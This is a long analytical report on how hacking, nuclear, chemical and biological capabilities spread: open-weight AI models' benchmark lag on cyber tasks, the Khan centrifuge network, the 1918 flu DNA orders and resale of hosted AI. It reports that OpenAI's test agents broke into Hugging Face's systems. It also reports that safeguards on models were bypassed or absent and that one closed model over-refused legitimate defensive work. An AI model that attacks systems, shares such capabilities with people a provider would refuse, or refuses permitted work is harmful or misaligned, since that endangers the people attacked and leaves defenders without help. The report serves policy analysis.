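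The agencies also used ExploitBench, which asks a model to build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the leading closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that specialises in such tests, similarly found that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks much more reliably than GLM-5.2 had, but produced no verified solution on the hardest set of problems.

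UK AISI and CAISI give no lag in months for Kimi K3. They call their assessment preliminary, and their overall cyber score for the model is less certain than those of other models because it is based only on ExploitBench. Even so, the best result by an open model on the network simulation rose from step 11 to step 17 between a model released in June and one launched in July, so an estimate of the lag may be out of date within a month.

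### Why the estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones in general capability, using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date, and the published figure is the average over all the days. Because every score is uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results. It treated the closed model as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

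Several other analyses cover cyber or general ability. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with the closed model it most resembled. Lyptus Research, as reported by The Decoder, measured how long a human would need to do the hacking tasks that models can complete. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a general index from Artificial Analysis and looks for the first closed model to reach each open model's score.

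| Analysis | What it measures | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | 70 narrow cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | Cyber tests combined | GLM-5.2 | About 4, from release dates |
| CAISI | All its tests combined | GLM-5.2 | About 6, from release dates |
| Epoch AI | Cyber tests combined (October 2026) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
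| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Length of cyber tasks | Open models generally | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January–May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 |
| yaroslavvb | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because of the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch's four-month lag becomes six months if the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's. The choice of tests also matters. Epoch finds open models further behind on hacking than in general, while CAISI finds GLM-5.2 further behind in general than on hacking, so it is unclear from these figures whether hacking ability spreads faster or slower than other abilities.

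Epoch gives two reasons why its general figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Closed laboratories also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the index leaves them out. CAISI's results fit the first reason. On a well-known public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On CAISI's own private test, they scored 42% and 61%. The private test may be harder, but GLM-5.2 also scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on it. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

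A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much worse the open model is. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that level, but by then the best closed model scored 60. The Lyptus figures can be used to convert a lag into a difference in capability. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every *d* months and open models trail by *L* months, open models can complete tasks 1/2^(*L*/*d*) as long. Lyptus put both *L* and *d* at 5.7 months, so the open models could handle tasks about half as long.

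The conversion assumes steady progress, but hacking ability has recently improved in jumps. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the previous trend on Epoch AI's index of about fifteen cyber tests. Most of those tests measure how well a model constructs attacks from known flaws. An open developer that kept to the old pace would need about seven months more than usual to match Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the April jump. Epoch's October figure for GLM-5.3 suggests that open models had not yet done so. If Epoch counted back from the model's announcement in August, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of January or February.

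### Safeguards on open and closed models

Both government bodies tested what models can do, and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards for its tests. A member of the public would get less help with an attack from those models. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, examined this difference by giving GLM-5.2 offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on a TechCrunch report. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on capability in the two fields.

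CAISI found GLM-5.2 somewhat more cautious. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build attacks step by step from known flaws, without an openly criminal purpose. The tasks and their wording probably explain much of the difference between the two evaluations. AISI also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of open models.

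These results describe the models as their developers released them. An open model with stronger safeguards would still stop a casual user, but not someone who removed them. Safeguards on closed models fail too. The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways to defeat them in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix a weakness for every user at once, which Z.ai can do only for people who use its own service.

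The measured lag therefore affects users differently, depending on their access to closed models. A security team that a closed laboratory has approved may have a capability for months before an open model matches it, while someone who can't get the capability from any closed model first gets it when the open model is released.

### Tests and actual attacks

Some tests now come close to what a criminal would want to do. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before all users have received them, and a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. In an October 2026 report, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 is already good enough for this purpose, so it hardly matters how far it is behind the best closed model.

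Epoch did this as research, so the result is evidence of capability, not misuse. Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, which sells security services, said that within days of GLM-5.2's release people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to adapt for hacking. That is a sign of criminal interest, but it doesn't show that anyone carried out an attack, or that the model would have made the difference if they did.

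Attacks with open models would also be hard to recognise, because a privately run copy leaves no records with any provider. Known cases will tend to involve hosted models instead. For example, terrorist groups have used commercial chatbots to plan attacks, according to a study mentioned in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A short list of known attacks with open models would therefore be weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

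In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were closed models able to carry out long tasks on their own. Epoch AI wrote afterwards that open-weight models could not yet hack at that level, and that OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to the models that could.

### What defenders gain

The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against that intrusion. A company under attack can run an open model on its own machines, so that records of the break-in, which may contain passwords and customers' data, stay within the company. The company also doesn't depend on a provider's willingness to help. Its investigators may have to ask a model how malicious code works, and a closed model that refuses as often as Opus 4.7 did in SaferAI's tests could be useless to them during an attack.

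AISI lists more general benefits of open models. Users can adapt them to specific tasks, pay only for computing, and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires direct access to the weights. The low price may matter most to a hospital or a small company with little money for security.

The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep each reported that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models on tests of investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry also suggested, without proof, that Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 partly by distilling two of those models. CAISI, by contrast, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the best closed models. But CAISI's cyber tests mainly involved building attacks and solving hacking puzzles, and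 an open model may be closer to the frontier on the work that defenders do most.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Papadatos has the stronger case where defence means updating thousands of old machines, because a free model doesn't shorten that job much. Delangue's argument works better for organisations like Hugging Face, which had the staff and computers to use an open model during an attack.

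## How trade in goods spreads a capability

Unlike someone who posts a file, a company that sells goods can refuse a buyer. Even so, weapons programmes have bought much of what they needed from law-abiding companies. Most of the parts have civilian uses, and the seller often can't tell, or doesn't ask, what a customer wants them for. Several programmes then struggled to make anything with the goods they bought.

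### Ordinary suppliers

Vacuum pumps, machine tools, drone motors and AI chips have many civilian buyers, so an order from a weapons programme may not look unusual. The Stimson Center's *Minding Our Business* (2009) reports that UN inspectors in the Iraqi desert found vacuum pumps made by the German company Leybold in 1991. Iraqi engineers had attached one to a cyclotron, which can be used to enrich uranium. No control list covered the pumps at the time, and Leybold had sold them innocently. The bad publicity led the company to draw up a charter that restricts its sales more tightly than the law does.

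A seller may know who buys its goods but not where they end up. From 1992 to 1994 the American company Allergan exported a new medicine for muscle disorders that contained traces of botulinum toxin, a potential biological weapon. One customer was the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, and the Red Crescent sent some of the medicine on to Iran, which was under a trade embargo. The US government fined Allergan in 1998. Some people inferred that the company had unwittingly helped an Iranian weapons programme, but the Stimson Center cites no evidence that the medicine reached such a programme.

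A buyer who expects a refusal can hide behind other firms. A front company places the order in its own name, a broker arranges the deal, and a freight forwarder organises the transport. Goods may also pass through a transit country, where a trader repacks them and sends them on to a customer unknown to the manufacturer. By 2007 more than $12 billion worth of American goods a year passed through the United Arab Emirates, too much for officials to inspect closely. Even governments don't always know whom they are dealing with. A freight forwarder working for the US State Department once subcontracted to a company owned by the arms trafficker Viktor Bout.

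Governments also knowingly approve sales to countries that want such weapons. *Exporting Mass Destruction?* (Fuhrmann, 2008) analysed licensed dual-use exports from the United States to 128 countries between 1991 and 2001. Fuhrmann expected governments to encourage this trade where they had security guarantees and restrict it where they saw a threat. Democracies did receive more, but having or pursuing weapons of mass destruction did not necessarily reduce a country's access. One likely reason is that a country can seek such weapons and still be a friend or a valued customer. The data cover only licensed sales, so they can't be used to tell whether any of the goods ended up in a weapon.

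### Chemical weapons in Iraq and Japan

In the early 1980s Iraq could not make the equipment or the starting chemicals (precursors) for chemical weapons. UNMOVIC (2006), the UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 war, found that the chemical weapons programme therefore depended on foreign technology, equipment and raw materials. The programme posed as a state pesticide enterprise to give contractors and suppliers a convincing reason to deal with it.

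Iraq could buy what it needed easily at first. Iraqi officials opened bank accounts, approached suppliers directly and signed contracts, and the suppliers normally arranged the shipping (UNMOVIC, 2005). The chemical weapons programme also had permission to buy for itself, according to UNMOVIC's *Compendium*. A number of governments began to require export licences for some of the chemicals only in 1984, after a UN mission confirmed that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq War.

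Production of the nerve agent VX went less well. According to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005), Iraq declared in 1996 that it had acquired about 650 tonnes of precursors for VX and produced another 60 tonnes of key precursors itself, but had made only 3.9 tonnes of the agent. That gap overstates how badly production failed, because Iraq still had about 150 tonnes of the acquired chemicals when it destroyed them in 1991. The figures are also Iraq's own, and it had earlier admitted only to laboratory research on VX. Inspectors had trouble checking such declarations from the sellers' side. In 1999, UNMOVIC's predecessor, UNSCOM, was still waiting for several governments to answer questions about Iraq's foreign purchases (UNSCOM 1999).

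UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq never solved some technical problems, including the poor quality of some of its agents. Iraq still maintained that the weapons had served their main purpose and made a significant difference to the outcome of the war with Iran. A programme can fall well short of a chemist's standards and still produce weapons that kill many people. Hymans made a similar argument about Soviet anthrax.

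In 2003 Iraq still needed foreign chemicals for nerve agents, but probably not for mustard gas. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the American-led invasion, judged from the available chemicals and other evidence that Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. A former Iraqi nerve agent expert thought significant production of nerve agents was possible within two years, but only with imported precursors. The group found no credible sign that Iraq had tried to buy large quantities of these precursors.

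Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had plenty of money and bought chemicals and equipment through companies it controlled. Its planned factory never produced sarin reliably in quantity, and the sarin it used on the subway was impure. The attack still killed more than a dozen people. As in Iraq, commercial suppliers could provide the inputs but not a well-run factory, and poor production reduced the harm without preventing it.

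### The Khan network

Most of the cost of the first atomic bombs went into producing enriched uranium and plutonium. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, and a plant needs thousands of them. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's centrifuge programme, built a business that sold centrifuges, their parts and eventually the plans for a bomb.

Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, trace the network to information that Khan stole or otherwise acquired in Europe in the 1970s. He learned how centrifuges worked and which firms made the parts. In a chronology, the Carnegie Endowment (2005) rates his knowledge of the firms as the more important. Pakistan's industry was too weak to make everything itself, so Khan bought from European companies through a network of businessmen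 and experts. In the late 1980s he began to use the same contacts to export.

His customers bought very different things. Someone who buys drawings or components has to work out how to make, assemble and run the machines. A "turnkey" package includes the complete plant, with manuals, training and technical help, so in principle the buyer only has to switch it on.

According to openDemocracy, Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of centrifuge designs in a Dubai hotel room in 1987, then struggled to buy the parts to build the machines. They resumed contact in 1993 and agreed to buy complete centrifuges and parts. In 1994 and 1995, Khan had two containers of P1 centrifuges sent to them, an older model that Pakistan was replacing. Albright and Hinderstein report that Iran received more documentation and, by 1996, drawings of the more advanced P2. Iranian officials acknowledged 13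 meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999.

North Korea received around two dozen centrifuges in about 2000, according to *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), from the British defence institute RUSI. An expert quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* says that Pakistan received missile technology in exchange. North Korea denied having a centrifuge programme and Pakistan denied any official nuclear cooperation, so this deal is much less well documented than the others. Iraq received an offer but did not become a customer. In October 1990 an intermediary offered its intelligence service a bomb design and help with enrichment. Iraqi weapons officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample, but the Gulf War began in January 1991 and they said they never received one.

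#### The Libyan order

Libya ordered 10,000 P2 centrifuges, enough to make highly enriched uranium for more than ten bombs a year, along with the supporting equipment and a workshop for making more parts. Each centrifuge has about 100 components, so Khan's associates needed around a million parts. Pakistan had supplied its own surplus machines to earlier customers, but for an order this large the network had to find manufacturers elsewhere.

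The Khan network divided the work between roughly half a dozen main workshops and chose each for its materials and equipment, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*. The best known was a factory in Malaysia. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that South African police raided a factory outside Johannesburg and found a two-storey steel processing system packed in 11 freight containers. Machine tools came from or through Spain and Italy. Most of the goods then travelled through Dubai, whose free trade zone had few meaningful controls.

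Many suppliers did not know what they were making. The network looked for countries with capable factories but weak export laws or little knowledge of nuclear technology, where nobody was likely to question the cover story. In early 2004 it was unclear whether the Malaysian factory knew that its parts were for centrifuges, and the ship's owner told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that the cargo had been labelled "building materials". South Africa and Turkey belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to control nuclear exports, but Albright and Hinderstein point out that firms there could buy from other members with almost no checks on the final use.

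#### How far Libya got

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reconstructed the Libyan programme from records, interviews, payments and traces of uranium on equipment, and reported the results in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). Libya first hired a foreign expert, who worked there from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing a working centrifuge. NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview* says he was reportedly a former employee of a German firm. Khan offered his services in January 1984, but Libyan officials thought the project too demanding for the country's industry. Libya bought centrifuge information from Khan between 1989 and 1991 and felt it had overpaid.

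In 1997 Libya received twenty assembled P1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more. Libyan technicians took until October 2000 to test a single machine successfully. They then began to connect machines into cascades, the linked groups that enrich uranium step by step, but had finished none by April 2002, when they packed up the equipment for security reasons. P2 parts for the big order began to arrive in quantity in December 2002. A year later Libya still had none of the rotating parts, so it could not assemble a centrifuge from that order.

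Libya had also received designs and manufacturing instructions for a 1960s Chinese nuclear warhead. Albright and Hinderstein write that the drawings covered 95 to 97 percent of the weapon and were far more detailed than anything public. Libya said it did nothing with them, and the IAEA found no sign that Libya had used them or could have made the components.

Libya thus bought the most and achieved the least, but this does not prove that the package could never have worked, because the network collapsed halfway through. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could have been making significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by the late 2000s. Other accounts, which RUSI summarises, blame a weak state that could not absorb the technology and left much of it in packing crates. The slow progress with the P1s supports the second view, since those machines had arrived years before the network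 collapsed. But Khan was also partly to blame, because he sold second-hand machines and had to replace some goods that were especially bad. The CIA believed he had charged $100 million, but the Libyans thought the price was $200 million.

The purchases still mattered. A 2004 IAEA report called the network "of decisive importance" to Libya's programme, and a decade of work with the hired expert had produced no working centrifuge. The other customers got much further. Iran, according to RUSI, had developed at least ten centrifuge models and enriched thousands of kilograms of material by 2023, while North Korea showed an American visitor about 2,000 apparently working centrifuges in 2010. Both countries also bought widely on their own, so it is hard to say how much of their progress they owed to Khan.

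#### How the network came to light

American intelligence had watched Khan since the late 1970s and by the late 1990s had signs of his dealings with Iran and North Korea. Pakistan denied the accusations. The United States would not or could not share enough evidence to change Pakistan's position, and it also had other interests in the country.

By 2003 Western agencies had informants inside Khan's network. That October the United States and Britain, with German and Italian help, diverted the German ship *BBC China*, which was carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. They removed five containers at the Italian port of Taranto but missed many Turkish-made parts on the same ship. Libya was already negotiating with both governments and renounced its weapons programmes in December. The Arms Control Association says Libya's disclosures forced Pakistan to investigate. Khan confessed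 in February 2004 and received a conditional pardon, followed by house arrest.

Governments could seize the parts, but the information was harder to recover. The IAEA was disturbed to find that much of it, including material on weapon design, existed as electronic files. Anyone in the network who kept a copy could easily share it.

### Whether states need foreign suppliers

Khan's customers may have been able to build centrifuges without him. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states can build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. The design has stayed the same while ordinary engineering has improved. Making centrifuges took advanced tools in the 1950s, but Kemp thinks this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

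His evidence is historical. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He also drew on formerly secret American and British government studies. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help, while Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) refers to 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Italy and Sweden are among the countries that developed centrifuges independently but never built a bomb.

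One of the American cases is less independent than it looks. In 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission hired Zippe, an engineer who had helped the Soviet Union develop a simple centrifuge, to reproduce that work at the University of Virginia. Union Carbide then set up a team of no more than 15 people, which made rapid progress within 15 months, according to Kemp's account as reported by the National Security Archive. The team's small size shows that the job took little labour, but its members could draw on a proven Soviet design, Zippe's results and American industry, none of which a poor country working alone would have had.

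As Jenkins describes it, Kemp's count covers states that built enrichment facilities, so we can learn little from it about states that gave up or never tried. Albright and Hinderstein directly contradict Kemp on Pakistan, which they say could not have developed centrifuges without extensive foreign assistance. But Pakistan's programme began in the 1970s, when, by Kemp's account, the barrier was still falling.

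There is less disagreement that foreign help saves time. Union Carbide concluded in the 1960s that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly, according to the National Security Archive. Albright and Hinderstein say that Khan's drawings and components let Iran skip many difficult research steps. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, notes that Kemp himself accepts that controls make the work harder. A state without foreign suppliers has to develop the technology and solve problems on its own, and may not manage to build high-performance machines.

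Kemp thinks one hard part remains, which is running a research and development programme. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions, and says technical barriers can make these weaknesses worse. If he is right, foreign supply matters most to the states least able to use it, because capable states can do without a supplier, though buying saves them time.

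### Synthetic DNA

Aum Shinrikyo had a trained virologist, Seiichi Endo, but according to Popular Science's *It’s easier than ever to make DNA from scratch*, the cult tried to obtain the Ebola virus and seems to have failed. Companies now make DNA to order, and EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) reports that gene-length pieces arrive in about a week. Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Popular Science that he found it hard to imagine someone with Endo's training being unable to assemble an influenza virus today.

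Esvelt's team tested whether DNA providers would sell the material to someone who should not have it. With FBI approval, the team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people, from 38 providers in October 2023 (the date is from UNMC). The buyer had no connection with influenza research, so a provider could have stopped the order by recognising the DNA or by checking the buyer.

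Thirty-six of the 38 companies shipped the DNA. Esvelt told a US Senate committee that the team received enough to make the virus three times over (*Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, 2024). Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) adds that 12 of the 13 members of the industry's trade body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, shipped it, and that only one company noticed the danger and asked for proof of biosafety approval. The companies broke no law. Many screened customers and orders, as UNMC notes, but their checks failed in this case.

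The experiment measured how easily someone could buy the DNA, but not how easily the buyer could turn it into a virus. Esvelt told the Senate that many high-school students could now assemble the pieces. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, since very few of its novices completed the central tasks. A trained virologist would find such work much easier. An ordinary buyer might also have aroused more suspicion than Esvelt's expert team did. The companies' failure to stop the orders therefore matters most if the buyer has the skill and lacks only the DNA.

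The Institute for Progress' *How to secure the DNA supply chain* reports that a company shipped a short fragment of the Ebola genome to the policy institute's shared office and asked no questions. A short fragment is not a virus, but the episode suggests that the companies' response to Esvelt's team was not unique to that test.

By the time Esvelt testified in July 2024, the trade body had asked Congress to regulate the industry. Esvelt said the companies did not want to sell hazardous DNA to unauthorised buyers, but had nobody to tell them which researchers and projects were legitimate. The scientists who reconstructed the 1918 virus had published its genome in 2005, so the companies' checks were the main remaining obstacle to a skilled buyer getting the DNA.

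## How commercial services spread a capability

Buyers of a commercial service get the effect of a capability but little of the skill behind it. Police who buy spyware can read a suspect's messages without employing anyone able to break into a phone, and a customer of a hosted AI model can get working code without knowing how to program. A company that sells DNA does less of the work for its customers, because a buyer who wants a virus still has to assemble it from the pieces.

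The seller can often monitor its customers and can cut them off, like any provider of hosted access. But a service depends on many other people, such as the specialists who supply its parts, the employees who can copy those parts and the resellers who find buyers. Any of them may pass the capability on to someone the seller would have refused.

### Spyware and its suppliers

Spyware for phones usually starts with a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has released a fix. The person who finds the flaw writes an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in, and can then report the flaw to the maker, sometimes for a reward, or sell the exploit to a broker. Spyware vendors buy exploits and also employ people to find flaws. A vendor usually has to join several exploits into a chain, because a modern phone has several layers of protection. It then adds a program to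 collect messages and recordings, servers to run the operation, and training for the customer. The customer is normally a government agency, which chooses whom to spy on.

Smeets ranked people first among the parts of a state's hacking capability, and an agency that buys spyware needs far fewer of them. But the agency still depends on the vendor. When Apple or Google fixes a flaw that the spyware exploits, the spyware stops working on updated phones until the vendor supplies a new exploit. A vendor can therefore end a customer's access by withholding new exploits.

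The vendors rely on other firms. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, mapped the market in *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024) and identified 49 vendors, 36 subsidiaries, 24 partner firms, 20 suppliers and 95 investors. With holding companies and named individuals, the data set covers 435 entities in 42 countries. It can include only firms and people that leave a public trace, which exploit brokers have good reasons to avoid.

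Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware, buys and uses large numbers of zero-days, according to *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review of such flaws (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). Despite sanctions, Intellexa was still in business in December 2025, when Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Sanctioned but Still Spying* (2025) and Google warned that Predator had allegedly targeted several hundred accounts.

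Governments are partly responsible for this market. *Permissive State Behaviours and Commercial Offensive Cyber Proliferation* (Mott, Shires and colleagues, 2024) examines how regulation, company law and diplomacy can encourage the trade as well as restrain it. Commercial hacking tools have legitimate uses in policing and corporate security, so a government that wants fewer of them abroad may still want to buy them.

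### Google's count of zero-days

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Google attributed 42 of the 90. It linked 18 definitely or probably to surveillance vendors and their customers (The Record, *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*) and 15 to state espionage groups (Decipher, *Google*, 2026). It attributed the other nine to financially motivated criminals. This was the first time Google had attributed more zero-days to vendors than to state groups.

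Vendors have a small lead over states, with 15 firm attributions to 12, the only kind reported in Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*. Since 48 of the 90 zero-days have no known user, a few more attributions could reverse the order. Google also revises its totals as old incidents come to light. Its first count for 2024 was 75, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024*.

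The figures also count flaws, not attacks or victims. Several of the exploit chains that researchers found in 2025 used three or more flaws. One spyware product for phones can therefore add three to the vendors' total, while a state group that breaks into a router may need only one. But vendors have become better at hiding their work, so Google probably misses some of it. Google also has an interest here, because it makes Android and Chrome, which spyware vendors attack, and sells security services.

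Charrier and colleagues take the vendors' rise as a sign that more kinds of customers than ever can use zero-days. This is plausible because a vendor can sell the same exploit chain to several governments, but the count doesn't include customers, so it can't confirm this. Exploits also spread without a vendor. Google thinks Chinese espionage groups have become better at sharing them with each other.

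### The Coruna exploit kit

In March 2026 Google published the history of an iPhone exploit kit that had three very different users within a year. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), the kit contained 23 exploits, combined into five complete chains, for iPhones running software released between September 2019 and December 2023.

Google first captured parts of the iPhone hacking kit in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance vendor was using them against carefully chosen targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used the same code on many hacked Ukrainian websites to attack selected iPhone owners in one area. By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China had put the whole kit on a large number of fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency and bank details. Those sites attacked any visitor with a vulnerable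 iPhone, regardless of location.

The criminals got a finished exploit kit. Its developers had documented the exploits extensively in English, and the most advanced exploits used techniques that were not public. The criminals only had to add their own program for stealing money. They had some skill, but there is no sign that they could have built the kit themselves.

The kit's age probably helped it spread. In January 2024, Apple fixed the flaw behind the first exploit that Google recovered, more than a year before Google caught anyone using the kit. An intelligence service that wants one particular person's messages can't count on that person having an outdated phone, but a thief can put up a website and wait for people who haven't updated theirs. An exploit may therefore lose most of its value to a government while it is still worth a lot to criminals.

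Google says it is unclear how the kit changed hands but thinks the transfer points to an active market in second-hand exploits. The Hacker News (2026) reports that iVerify, a phone security company, called the criminal campaign the first known mass attack on iPhones. iVerify described Coruna as a case of spyware-grade tools passing from commercial vendors to states and then to criminals. It also found similarities between Coruna and earlier tools made by groups linked to the US government.

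Coruna isn't the only such case. Two weeks later Google Threat Intelligence Group described DarkSword, another iPhone exploit chain that several groups had adopted.

### The Trenchant manager

Exploits can also leave a company through someone it trusts. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former general manager of Trenchant, pleaded guilty in the United States to stealing trade secrets. Trenchant is a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris and makes hacking tools for the US government and its close allies. According to US prosecutors, Williams took at least eight exploit components over about three years and sold them to a Russian broker, who promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The broker advertised that it supplied the Russian government.

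Vetting customers could not have prevented this, because Trenchant did not choose the buyer. Williams was also senior enough to have legitimate access to the tools. Stealing an exploit is harder to notice than stealing a centrifuge, because an exploit is a file and copying it leaves the original in place.

Some people have connected the two cases. The headline of VPN Central's *Coruna iPhone exploit kit tied to Russian spies* calls it likely that the kit came from tools stolen from an American contractor. That would explain the native English, the resemblance that iVerify noticed and the Russian user. It fits less well with the fact that Google saw the surveillance vendor's customer using the kit before the Russian group did, although Google may not have noticed the users in the order they got it. Two of the exploits use flaws that the security company Kaspersky had found in a 2023 spying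 campaign, but these flaws were public by 2025, so the overlap does little to identify who built the kit. The link to a contractor is a reasonable guess, but Google has not confirmed it.

### Hosted AI and its resellers

A spyware vendor has a few customers who each pay a great deal, so it can vet each one closely. By contrast, Lohn (2026) pointed out in testimony to a US congressional commission on China that AI companies' business often depends on giving access at extreme scale. These companies have to leave most of the vetting to software.

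Commercial AI providers catch some dangerous customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some by state-backed hackers, fraudsters and commercial spyware vendors. One group, whose methods resembled those of the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, used AI at nearly every stage of its attacks on Ukrainian officials, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Such a group already has skilled people, so the service mainly saved it labour. Anthropic detected these cases and chose to publish them, so we can't infer from them how many others it missed.

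Customers an AI company would refuse can buy access through a reseller. Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China, but proxy services sell access to them and to other American models. A proxy service opens many accounts under false names and spreads its customers' requests over them. When Anthropic closes one account, the service opens another. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying a single network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed different customers' traffic.

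Legitimate partners can also hide who the customers are. AI developers sell access through cloud companies and through aggregators, which offer many developers' models from a single account. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warn in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that some aggregators automatically conceal information about the user. The developer then sees the aggregator but not the user, much as a centrifuge-parts maker saw only a trader in Dubai. The agencies also describe Chinese companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of programmers.

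Anthropic accuses two Chinese developers of acting as unannounced resellers of Claude. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the company said Moonshot AI used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to secretly forward about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude within ten days. The customers thought the answers came from Moonshot's Kimi. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar. If Anthropic is right, neither the customers nor Anthropic had agreed to this. Some of the forwarded conversations contained sensitive information.

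### From paid access to a free download

Resale lets someone use a hosted model for as long as the account lasts. Distillation can turn that temporary use into a lasting copy of some of the model's abilities. A developer collects the model's answers to many questions, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. The developer often wants the reasoning behind the answers too, because a model can learn more from worked solutions than from final answers alone.

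A small number of examples can be enough to train a model for a narrow purpose. A Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated these with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is being able to use one expensive query repeatedly.

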